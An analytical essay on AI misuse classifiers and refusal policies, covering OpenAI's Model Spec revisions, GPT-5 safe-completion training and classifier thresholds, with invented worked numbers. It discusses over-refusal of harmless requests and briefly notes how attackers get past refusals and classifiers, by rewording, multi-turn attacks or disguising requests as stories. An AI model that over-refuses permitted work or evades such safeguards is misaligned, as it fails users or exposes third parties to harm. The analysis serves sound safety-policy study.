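# Better misuse classifiers and looser refusal policies in AI assistants

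## What refusals and misuse classifiers do, and three ways to use a better one

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for the general public. A small share of requests could help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a company's network. Developers deal with these requests in two main ways. They train the assistant to refuse some of them, and they run misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that flag harmful requests or answers. These classifiers either run separately from the assistant or read its internal state.

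Both methods sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. A nurse with a question about overdoses may get a refusal, while somebody with a good cover story gets help. During 2025 and 2026, developers made their classifiers considerably more accurate, and several also permitted more sensitive content, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the greater accuracy made this possible. A developer with a better classifier can stop more harmful requests, block fewer harmless ones, or rewrite its rules to permit things it used to prohibit. It can truthfully announce that its safeguards have improved in all three cases, but how much harm still gets through depends heavily on which option it chose.

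### One request, from question to answer

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user who asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project, or building explosives, and the request could be worded the same way in each case. This is a dual-use request, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses and the user's intent is unclear.

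A developer writes a content policy in advance to set which outputs it allows. OpenAI's best-known one is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Help with making a bomb falls under the hard rules. Defaults govern things like tone, or whether the assistant will insult a user who asks to be roasted. The Model Spec is a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of current behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not fully match it. The Spec covers only the model, while monitoring, enforcement and customer usage policies are separate layers.

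Classifiers need written rules of their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call their rules a constitution, which lists restricted and permitted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates many example requests and answers from both lists, and the researchers train the classifier on them.

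The permitted list helps define the boundary between legitimate and harmful requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an openly available classifier, points out that a topic label such as "cyber abuse" covers both kinds, so labelling requests by topic doesn't specify where the boundary is. The HaloGuard constitution therefore also lists contexts to preserve, including defensive analysis, journalism and support for victims.

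Suppose the developer runs an input classifier for explosives, and a user asks the fireworks question. The classifier scores the question, and the system blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the question goes to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models as classifiers, which works but adds computation to every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead uses probes, which are small models that take the assistant's internal activations as input. Because the assistant computes those activations anyway, probes add almost no computation.

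The two kinds also combine well. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and pass the uncertain middle to a language model, which they need for less than a tenth of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only the flagged part to one that uses more. A false alarm in the first stage then takes some extra compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the first stage can flag many requests.

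If the fireworks question passes the classifier, the assistant's response depends on its own training. Under refusal training, the model either complies fully or declines, depending on how harmful the prompt looks. The GPT-5 system card describes OpenAI's newer method, safe completion, which trains the model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows. For the fireworks question, the model could point the user to fire codes and the manufacturer's data sheet but leave out the working details of a firing circuit.

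An output classifier may then check the answer. Sharma and colleagues built one that scores the text at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the assistant produces it. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the classifier stops the answer if the score passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues later built a classifier that scores the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

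When a classifier blocks a request, the developer can use a fallback, which sends the request to another model instead of refusing it. For example, flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that Anthropic released in 2026, go to Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less useful to someone with bad intentions. Developers can also offer trusted access, with weaker restrictions for people whose identity or profession they have checked. Anthropic runs such a programme for life scientists.

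Monitoring can continue after the assistant answers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction to each conversation that prompts Claude to rate the conversation. The rating includes the kind of harm involved, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. It comes too late to stop the answer, but Anthropic can use it to find misuse that its other classifiers missed.

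### What counts as an error

A false positive is an allowed request that the classifier blocks. A miss, or false negative, is a prohibited request or answer that gets through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines them in much the same way, as the classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules and failing to fire on content inside it.

Whether a block is an error depends on what the policy allows. If the policy permits general questions about igniting fireworks, blocking this one is a false positive. If the policy prohibits them, the block is correct and letting the question through would be a miss, even though the user, the question and the danger are the same.

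Over-refusal is slightly different from a false positive. It means refusing a request that the assistant could have answered safely, whether or not the written rule required the refusal. Anthropic deliberately blocks professional virology on Fable 5 because it regards the field as dual-use. A vaccine researcher who runs into that block has arguably met an over-refusal, since she would have done no harm with the answer. The refusal is not a false positive, though, because the classifier followed its rules.

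Anthropic also blocks content that is very likely benign but sits next to the dual-use area, which it calls a safety margin. These blocks count as false positives, even though Anthropic accepted them deliberately.

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large benchmark of this kind, contains 80,000 of them, including a hard subset of 1,000, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts. Without the toxic prompts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Conversely, OpenAI notes that a model can be safe by refusing everything.

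*OR-Bench* also calls refusal "a false binary", since some responses neither refuse nor provide the harmful part. This also complicates counting misses, because a count treats an answer that gives away a little harmful information the same as one that gives away a lot.

Precision and residual risk are also easy to confuse. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are prohibited. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all safeguards have acted, and it comes from requests the classifier didn't stop.

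### Peltzman's argument about cars

Economists have argued for half a century about how people respond to safety improvements, mostly in driving. In 1975 Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago argued that seat belts encourage more reckless driving because they make a crash less harmful to the driver. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recounts finding that the US safety regulations of 1966 caused more accidents, but that these tended to be less harmful, so total driver deaths did not change. Offsetting means using a safety improvement to take on more risk, which cancels part or all of the safety gain.

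*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes how a driver might respond to an airbag, which makes driving at any given speed less dangerous. He can keep driving at the same speed and be safer. He can speed up until he is as likely to get hurt as before, or speed up by less and keep some of the added safety. He can also speed up so much that he is less safe than he was without the airbag. All of these are possible in theory, and only data can show which one happens.

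Winston and colleagues' own data covered 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. Airbags and antilock brakes had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they infer that drivers traded the protection for quicker trips. The inference is uncertain because they did not measure speed. Their original sample also included only 32 accidents with even a possible injury, so they could have missed a real benefit.

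Other studies reached different results. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefit of the devices appeared to be much larger. Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. That somewhat understates the disagreement. Winston and colleagues cite a 1998 paper in which O'Neill and Williams claim that empirical studies have repeatedly refuted the hypothesis.

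So offsetting may occur, and its size varies from case to case. It should be easier to check for with AI assistants in one respect, because the developer writes the content policy, sets the threshold and often publishes its reasons. Drivers don't record that they speed up because of their seat belts, so Peltzman had to infer any such effect from death statistics. However, the harm from a misused assistant can fall on people who never used it, whereas a driver bears much of the extra risk himself.

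### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier gives every request a score. In this made-up example, scores for benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores for harmful requests follow N(3,1). The two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With the threshold at t, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − 3). At a threshold of 2, the classifier blocks 2.3% of benign requests and misses 15.9% of harmful ones.

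Now the developer trains a better classifier, which moves the harmful scores to N(4,1) and leaves the benign scores unchanged. The miss rate becomes Φ(t − 4), and the developer has to choose t again. Leaving it at 2 keeps false positives at 2.3% and cuts misses to 2.3%. Raising it to 3 keeps misses at 15.9% and cuts false positives to 0.135%. Setting it at 2.5 cuts both rates, but each by less.

Real traffic is overwhelmingly benign, so take a million requests of which 100 are harmful:

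| Classifier and threshold | False-positive rate | Benign requests blocked | Miss rate | Harmful requests let through | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 2 | 2.3% | 22,700 | 15.9% | 16 | 0.4% |
| New, 2 | 2.3% | 22,700 | 2.3% | 2 | 0.4% |
| New, 2.5 | 0.62% | 6,200 | 6.7% | 7 | 1.5% |
| New, 3 | 0.135% | 1,350 | 15.9% | 16 | 6% |
| New, 3.5 | 0.023% | 230 | 30.9% | 31 | 23% |

With the threshold at 3, the new classifier cuts wrongful blocks by 94%, which users would notice, and raises precision from about 0.4% to about 6%. Sixteen harmful requests still get through, the same number as before.

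With the threshold left at 2, the new classifier lets through two harmful requests instead of sixteen. Precision hardly changes, because the fourteen extra correct blocks are few compared with the 22,700 wrongful ones. The threshold of 3.5 has the best precision in the table, but it lets through nearly twice as many harmful requests as the old classifier did. A gain in precision alone therefore doesn't show whether residual risk has risen or fallen.

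Kramár and colleagues pick a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. They give a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to misses, and 2 to false positives on benign security questions that resemble attacks. Wrongly blocking an ordinary request thus counts ten times as much as a miss, which makes sense because real attacks are rare among ordinary requests.

With the same ten-to-one ratio, the best threshold in the invented example is μ/2 + ln(10)/μ, where μ is the mean of the harmful scores. That is about 2.27 for the old classifier and 2.58 for the new one. With each classifier at its best threshold, the upgrade cuts false positives from 1.2% to 0.5% and misses from 23% to 7.7%. So a developer whose priorities have not changed would still raise its threshold after the upgrade. A higher threshold, or a drop in wrongful blocks, is therefore weak evidence that a developer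 has traded safety for convenience.

Real classifiers are more complicated than two bell curves because their error rates vary with the type of request. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of benign security questions that look like attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. If a developer reports a single false-positive rate or miss rate, that figure depends on which requests it chose to test.

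People also try again. If each attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of getting through, someone who tried five times would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 2.3% miss rate, that chance would be 11%. Independence is a crude assumption, since a persistent attacker learns from each failure, but the calculation helps show why a modest-looking miss rate can matter.

### Fewer misses, fewer false positives, or a new rule

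With a better classifier, one of the thresholds of 2 and 3 turns the whole gain into fewer misses, and the other turns it all into fewer false positives. Fewer false positives help the nurse and the security engineer but leave the harm from misses unchanged. Most developers will probably choose a threshold between the two. The same 100 requests are harmful in every row of the table, so anyone with the data could compare the rows.

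Changing the content policy to permit what was once prohibited breaks that comparison, because it changes what counts as an error. Suppose the developer of the new classifier, with the threshold at 3, decides to permit 40 of the 100 harmful requests and retrains the classifier to let all 40 through. At a miss rate of 15.9%, the classifier misses 9 or 10 of the 60 requests that are still prohibited, so reported misses drop from 16 to about 10. But about 50 requests that the old policy prohibited now get an answer, up from 16.

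Whether the world is worse off depends on those 40. They may have come mostly from curious people whom the old rule treated as suspects, in which case the new rule corrects a mistake. Or some may have been dangerous, and the developer has decided the benefit to everyone else is worth the risk. The error rates cannot distinguish these cases, because both are measured against whatever policy is in place.

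In practice, accuracy gains and rule changes tend to happen together. With a constitutional classifier, the developer edits the written lists, generates new training data from them and retrains, which can both make the classifier more accurate and change what it blocks. For Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, retrained the classifier, and then reported fewer false positives. *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes a fall in cybersecurity false positives "in part" to a new permission to use the model for discovering software vulnerabilities. That part of the fall came from Anthropic's decision to allow those requests rather than from a more accurate classifier.

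### Four questions for any release

To find out how a developer used a particular classifier improvement, one has to ask what improved, what the developer loosened, whether it linked the two, and what it published about the misuse its classifier missed.

An improvement in a classifier means little unless we know what was held fixed. When Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers, they set the thresholds so that each system refuses 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then count how often testers get past it. Presumably very few of those conversations concern weapons, so this holds false positives roughly constant, and any improvement must come from fewer misses. An announcement that users will see fewer blocks doesn't show what was held fixed.

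A developer can loosen a refusal policy by raising a threshold, rewriting a rule, replacing refusals with a fallback, or opening trusted access to a new profession. OpenAI argues that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Public rules also help people judge changes in behaviour. If an assistant begins to answer questions it used to refuse, people can tell whether the developer intended the change only by comparing the old rule with the new one.

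Releasing a better classifier and a looser refusal rule at the same time doesn't show that one led to the other. Sometimes a developer says that better safeguards made it comfortable with a looser rule. That is offsetting by the developer's own account, though perhaps only partial, and total harm may still have fallen. Without such a statement, the rule may have changed for unrelated reasons, such as customer complaints, pressure from a competitor, or a change of mind about what is harmful.

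Misses are the hardest to learn about, and developers publish much less on them than on false positives. If a report gives only a fall in false positives, misses may have halved, stayed level or doubled, as the lower rows of the table show. Zhang and colleagues are more informative because they report on both. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their self-assessment method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these percentages exclude harmful conversations that both systems miss, and nobody has counted those.

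## OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec

On February 12, 2025, OpenAI replaced the first version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The new version allowed more discussion of controversial subjects and relaxed the rule on sexual content. Around the same time, OpenAI removed most of ChatGPT's on-screen content warnings. This is an early case of looser rules, and there is little evidence that a better safeguard led to them.

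OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* in May 2024. OpenAI wrote it for researchers and data labellers to use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but had not yet used it in that form. By the version of February 12, 2025, OpenAI was training its models to follow the document. It had grown to 63 pages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

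The February version gives each rule a level of authority. The hard rules are at the platform level. Users and outside developers can override user-level defaults with an explicit instruction, and context alone can override guideline-level defaults. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies permission to swear. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the old rules stood above this hierarchy but are now part of it, so whoever controls the platform level can change all the others.

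### What changed between May 2024 and February 2025

Most of the changes on sensitive topics are in two sections. "Stay in bounds" lists the situations where the model should hold back, and "Seek the truth together" covers opinion and controversy.

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusal | An open-ended list of key rules | A list that OpenAI calls comprehensive | Looser |
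| Sex and gore | Nothing unsuitable for a professional setting | No erotica or extreme gore, with exceptions for context | Looser |
| Controversial topics | "Inform, not influence" | "No topic is off limits" | Looser |
| Dangerous information | No instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | No detailed steps for any illicit or harmful activity | Stricter |
| Text the user supplies | Never refuse to translate or analyse it | Limited help, without improving dangerous details | Stricter |
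| Political persuasion | No separate rule on targeting | No content designed to manipulate particular people or groups | Stricter |

The February text changed the grounds for refusal on every topic. It says the model should "never refuse a request unless required to do so by the chain of command", OpenAI's name for the hierarchy of instructions. The model should therefore answer any request that falls under none of the listed restrictions. The May version also encouraged the model to assume good intentions, but its list "isn't meant to be exhaustive", which left more room for cautious refusals.

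The May rule on sexual content covered everything "Not Safe For Work", defined as "content that would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting". That included slurs and unsolicited profanity as well as erotica. OpenAI's February rule is narrower. It bans "erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, or extreme gore", but exempts "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. The exemption for creative contexts could cover most erotica, since most erotica is creative writing, but one of OpenAI's examples limits it. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model may decline or write a version without explicit details, but an explicit version breaks the rule.

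The Model Spec prohibits only sexual content involving minors in all circumstances. Erotica falls into a less restricted category called "sensitive content", and a note said that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode". OpenAI was "exploring how to let developers and users generate erotica and gore" in age-appropriate contexts, while still ruling out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In May 2024 it had only been "exploring whether we can responsibly provide" such content. The February 2025 rule still prohibited erotica, however. OpenAI later planned an adult mode for ChatGPT and then shelved it.

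OpenAI argues that "refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the prevailing view. If a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 massacre. Changing the subject or giving a pleasant history of the square's monuments instead would break the guideline. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should make the case for taxes.

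OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the announcement of the new version, sums up the principle as "no idea is inherently off limits", except where the model would seriously harm the user or other people. The principle covers discussion but not every kind of help. In the Spec's examples, the model explains what ISIS is but refuses to write a recruitment pamphlet for it.

The stricter rules mostly concern practical help with harmful acts. The model may describe methamphetamine in general terms, but it may not give quantities, temperatures or reaction times, even for a historical question. This partly spells out an older rule, since the May version already banned facilitating illegal activity. But the May version also encouraged the model to share information that was easy to find online, and the February rule makes no exception for such information.

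For some dual-use requests, the right answer depends on the user's stated intent. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb so that he can buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. If he asks only for the volume, it should do the calculation without asking what he is planning. The formula is harmless in both cases, but OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has announced a criminal plan would implicitly endorse it.

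### ChatGPT's orange warnings

ChatGPT used to mark some sensitive conversations with orange warnings. Success magazine reported that these often appeared unnecessarily and users found them intrusive. OpenAI removed them in February 2025, except in certain cases that violate its content policy.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the removal of ChatGPT's warnings was part of the new Spec, according to Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasn't changed* (2025). The spokesperson said the removal did not affect the model's responses and only changed how OpenAI communicates its policies to users. If so, users who saw fewer warnings might have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had become more permissive. The warnings may have discouraged some misuse, but OpenAI has not published evidence either way.

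### Did a safety improvement pay for it?

OpenAI does not mention a better misuse classifier in its announcement of the Spec, which would have been an obvious place to mention one if it had made the company comfortable with looser rules. The only measured improvement OpenAI reports there is in how well its models adhere to the Spec.

To measure how well its models follow the Spec, OpenAI used models and human experts to produce challenging prompts for each principle. OpenAI found that its models adhered to the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024. It acknowledges that policy changes may explain some of the difference, but believes most of it comes from better alignment.

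That judgment is hard to check because a change of rules can raise the score by itself. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and a new rulebook changes the correct response to 20 of them from refusing to answering. Suppose also that the old model follows the old rules 90% of the time on both the changed and unchanged prompts. Under the new rulebook, it gets 72 of the 80 unchanged prompts right but only 2 of the 20 changed ones, for a total of 74. It gets the other 18 changed prompts wrong because it refuses them, as its old rules required.

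Suppose a new model follows the new rules 90% of the time and scores 90. Adherence seems to have risen by 16 points, even though each model follows the rules of its own time equally well. Scoring both models on only the 80 unchanged prompts would show no difference. OpenAI released its test prompts, so outside researchers could attempt this comparison for any old model they can still run.

Even a real rise in adherence might not make anyone safer. A model follows the Spec both when it refuses to help build a bomb and when it answers a question about Tiananmen Square. The announcement doesn't separate these two kinds of adherence, so most of the improvement may have come from answering questions that earlier models wrongly refused. In that case, over-refusal would have fallen while the model still failed to refuse harmful requests as often as before.

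Later tests are somewhat more informative. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a new OpenAI test suite, and OpenAI published the results for each section of the Spec, so readers can at least look at "Stay in bounds" separately from the sections on style. The suite scores older models against newer policies, though OpenAI believes this has only a small effect.

Outsiders have started to measure adherence too. *SpecEval* (2025) tests 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using language models as judges. It also suggests that some rules may be badly worded, in which case a low score isn't necessarily the model's fault. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and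 what they do to ensure it.

Better adherence could still have contributed indirectly, if OpenAI wrote finer rules because its models could now follow them. A ban on everything unsuitable for the office is fairly easy to follow, but a rule that allows a love scene until it becomes explicit requires a model that can tell when that happens. Mashable raises a similar possibility about o3, a model that reasons through a request before answering, but calls the benefit hypothetical. ChatGPT users did not get o3 until April 2025, two months after the new Spec.

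OpenAI comes closest to making this link near the end of its announcement, where it describes its goal as enabling new uses safely, guided by research. That is too general to count as saying that a particular safety gain justified a particular looser rule. On the public evidence, I would not classify the February revision as offsetting.

### Complaints, principle and politics

If better safeguards don't explain the change, several other things might, and user complaints are the best documented of these. OpenAI credits external feedback and its own research for the update, and says pilot studies with about 1,000 people directly informed some edits. Success describes complaints on OpenAI's developer forum that ChatGPT avoided celebrity deaths, natural disasters and violent passages in fiction. Those are plain cases of over-refusal, and fixing them reduces safety little, if at all.

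Complaints also matter commercially. The February Spec gives developers wide latitude partly because OpenAI trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". The same reasoning presumably applies to ChatGPT.

OpenAI argues from principle, calling the freedom to have, hear and discuss ideas a foundation of a self-governing society. It also worries that an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could shut some viewpoints out of public life by repeatedly avoiding them. OpenAI concedes that the model's neutrality is controversial because it may extend to matters that some people consider morally wrong.

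The political explanation rests mostly on timing. The new Spec came out three weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency, when several technology companies were seeking better relations with him. *Model Specs*, an article from the German technology publisher heise, connects the Spec to these efforts, noting that Mark Zuckerberg had promised freer expression on Meta's platforms and that Meta had agreed to pay Trump $25 million over his suspended accounts. The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI's announcement gives no political reason for the update.

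The May 2024 text helps separate these explanations because OpenAI published it six months before Trump won the election. It already encouraged the model to present views from any point on the opinion spectrum, and one of its examples was a request to argue in favour of a violent extremist. OpenAI was also already considering adult content. OpenAI was therefore moving in this direction before the political climate of early 2025, although that climate could have influenced how prominently it advertised the change.

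### The Raine family's allegation

Adam Raine's parents make a much more serious claim about the two versions in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. They sued that August, and in October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its suicide protections twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to increase engagement. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary from the family's side, sets out their argument.

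The first alleged weakening was a real change of approach. TIME quotes OpenAI guidelines from July 2022 that instructed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instead wrote that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, calls these rules contradictory.

The press summary describes continued engagement as the primary instruction and the ban on enabling self-harm as secondary. OpenAI's May text ranks them the opposite way, with the ban as a hard rule and the instruction to stay in the conversation as a default. But a model might not reliably learn that ranking in training, so Edelson's concern about conflicting instructions doesn't depend on which one ranks higher.

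The document gives less support to the claim about February 2025. According to the press summary, OpenAI downgraded the ban to an instruction to take care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports the allegation that the revision removed suicide and self-harm from a list. The Spec's section on disallowed content does omit them, but a separate platform-level rule, headed "Do not encourage self-harm", keeps the wording "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the accompanying example, the model declines to describe suicide methods and directs the user to a crisis line.

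The February text does support the family's account in one respect, because it strengthened the instruction about staying in the conversation from "should not" to "should never change or quit the conversation". Whether this affected Adam Raine depends on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model he used, which the text of the Spec cannot show.

The family also points to his usage. According to the press summary, he had a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, 17% of which did. The timing fits their account, but a worsening crisis could produce the same pattern. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also list updates to GPT-4o on January 29 and March 27, so the Spec was not the only change.

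OpenAI declined to comment on the specifics and said it continuously refines its systems to improve safety, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. The family was seeking a jury trial when it amended the complaint in October 2025, and no court had yet ruled on the new claims.

### Later versions, to August 2026

OpenAI's release notes describe four further updates to the Spec. The September 12, 2025 update loosened the approach to refusals by adopting safe completion, which lets the model give partial help that would not meaningfully facilitate harm. It also added restrictions for agents, models that can take actions as well as answer questions. Agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to and avoid irreversible side effects where possible.

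The next two updates tightened the rules on mental health and minors. On October 27, 2025, five days after the Raines amended their complaint, OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance to signs of delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on itself. On December 18, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. With these users, the model should refuse to engage in immersive roleplay that involves self-harm, sex or violence, or to help them keep harm secret from others.

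The August 18, 2026 update, the newest version as of late that month, clarified how the model should handle relationships with teenagers and questions that rest on false premises. It also removed guidance that OpenAI considered outdated for models that reason before answering. OpenAI's four summaries mention neither a return to broader refusals on controversial topics nor permission for the model to write erotica.

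## Safe-completion training in GPT-5

The September 2025 update to the Model Spec adopted safe completions, which OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to give. When OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, it published a paper comparing this method with refusal training. In the same paper, OpenAI describes a looser policy on questions about crime and justifies it by the better judgment of its newer models. OpenAI did not justify its February 2025 Model Spec this way, so GPT-5 is a much clearer case of a developer using an improvement in its models to permit more. But harmful answers also seem to have become rarer and less severe.

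OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model that answers most questions, a slower one called GPT-5 Thinking that reasons before it answers, and a router that picks between them. Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns GPT-5 Thinking, which the company compares with o3, an older reasoning model it had trained to refuse.

### Three kinds of answer

Refusal training depends on guessing what the user wants. OpenAI gave o3 two requests for the same details of a circuit that lights fireworks remotely. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with a list of components. The other opened by asking how to light the charge remotely, and o3 refused outright. A user who was refused could have reworded the question and got the details.

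Safe-completion training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI sorts its safety-related prompts into categories such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy, and writes a specification of safe and unsafe answers for each. To make an example, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt with the specification attached, instructs it to consult the specification, and records its reasoning and answer. Another model checks the answers against the specification, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. It then removes the specification from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them.

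OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o3 and for an earlier model, o1. Those models learned to choose between complying and refusing, whereas GPT-5 learned to choose among three responses:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the subject but doesn't ban it;
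- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether he can pay for gum and walk out of the shop with earbuds in his bag. The model works out that he wants help with theft, declines, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

### Helpfulness times safety

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Two other models do the scoring. One gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean a borderline or minor one. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly,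 by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

r = h · s

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question and the model could answer it in three ways. With made-up scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| High-level answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

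The high-level answer gets by far the highest reward. The full answer is more helpful, but its low safety score cancels most of the benefit, and the bare refusal is completely safe but barely helpful. A severe violation would get no reward, however helpful it was. If OpenAI added the two scores instead of multiplying them, an answer with h = 1 and s = 0 would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

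For any answer that fully complies with the policy, s is 1 and the reward equals h. The training therefore pushes the model to help as much as the policy allows, and the policy largely determines how much harm the resulting answers can do.

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars, and a general overview scores 0.7 for helpfulness while a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.4. If the policy bans anything that resembles advice, the overview might score 0.3 for safety and earn 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the refusal earns more. If the policy permits overviews, the overview earns 0.7, more than the refusal. The training method and the overview's usefulness to a thief are the same in both cases.

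Multiplying the scores also allows some small violations. Starting from the high-level answer in the table, suppose the model adds a detail that raises h from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers s from 1.0 to 0.9. The reward rises from 0.70 to 0.72. OpenAI describes its aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but a strict constraint would give the more detailed answer no reward. How often a violation raises the reward depends on how sharply the safety score drops near the policy line, and OpenAI's paper gives no figures for that.

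### From "advice or instructions" to "meaningful facilitation"

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The old policy was based on the user's request. The model was supposed to refuse if the user sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to seeking them.

Under the new policy, the model's answer must not provide "meaningful facilitation", which means help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for crimes can all count if they are actionable or targeted enough. The model may still give more general information. For example, if asked about car thieves' most effective tactics, it may now give a broad overview of commonly known methods.

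OpenAI considers the old approach appropriate for early models such as the 2023 version of GPT-4, which did not reason before answering. It argues that outright refusal wastes newer reasoning models' ability to handle requests with more nuance. So OpenAI used some of the improvement in its models' judgment to answer requests that they would previously have refused. This is offsetting if the newly permitted answers carry any risk, and some of them probably do, since even commonly known methods of car theft will be new to some would-be thieves.

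However, the new rule is stricter about detail. Under the old approach, an innocent-sounding request could get a full answer, as o3's response to the fireworks question shows. GPT-5 withheld the specifications when given the same request, because the new rule restricts actionable detail even when the user's purpose seems harmless. The model should refuse to give even harmless general information if the user announces a plan to do harm, as in the Model Spec's example of the spherical bomb.

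OpenAI allowed the model to give general answers more often and detailed ones less often. Total harm could fall even though the model refuses less, if most of the harm comes from operational detail, as OpenAI assumes. Total harm could rise if a general overview is often enough for a criminal, or if people can piece together the details from several permitted answers.

A more capable model may be better at judging where to stop, but its general answers may also be more useful to a criminal, because it can pick out the methods that work. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry, a level that triggers extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

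### OpenAI's two comparisons

OpenAI tested safe completion on two pairs of models. It built the first pair for a controlled experiment, with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Both models had the same architecture and amount of safety training, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The second pair was two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. They also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so any difference in their results might have little to do with safe completion.

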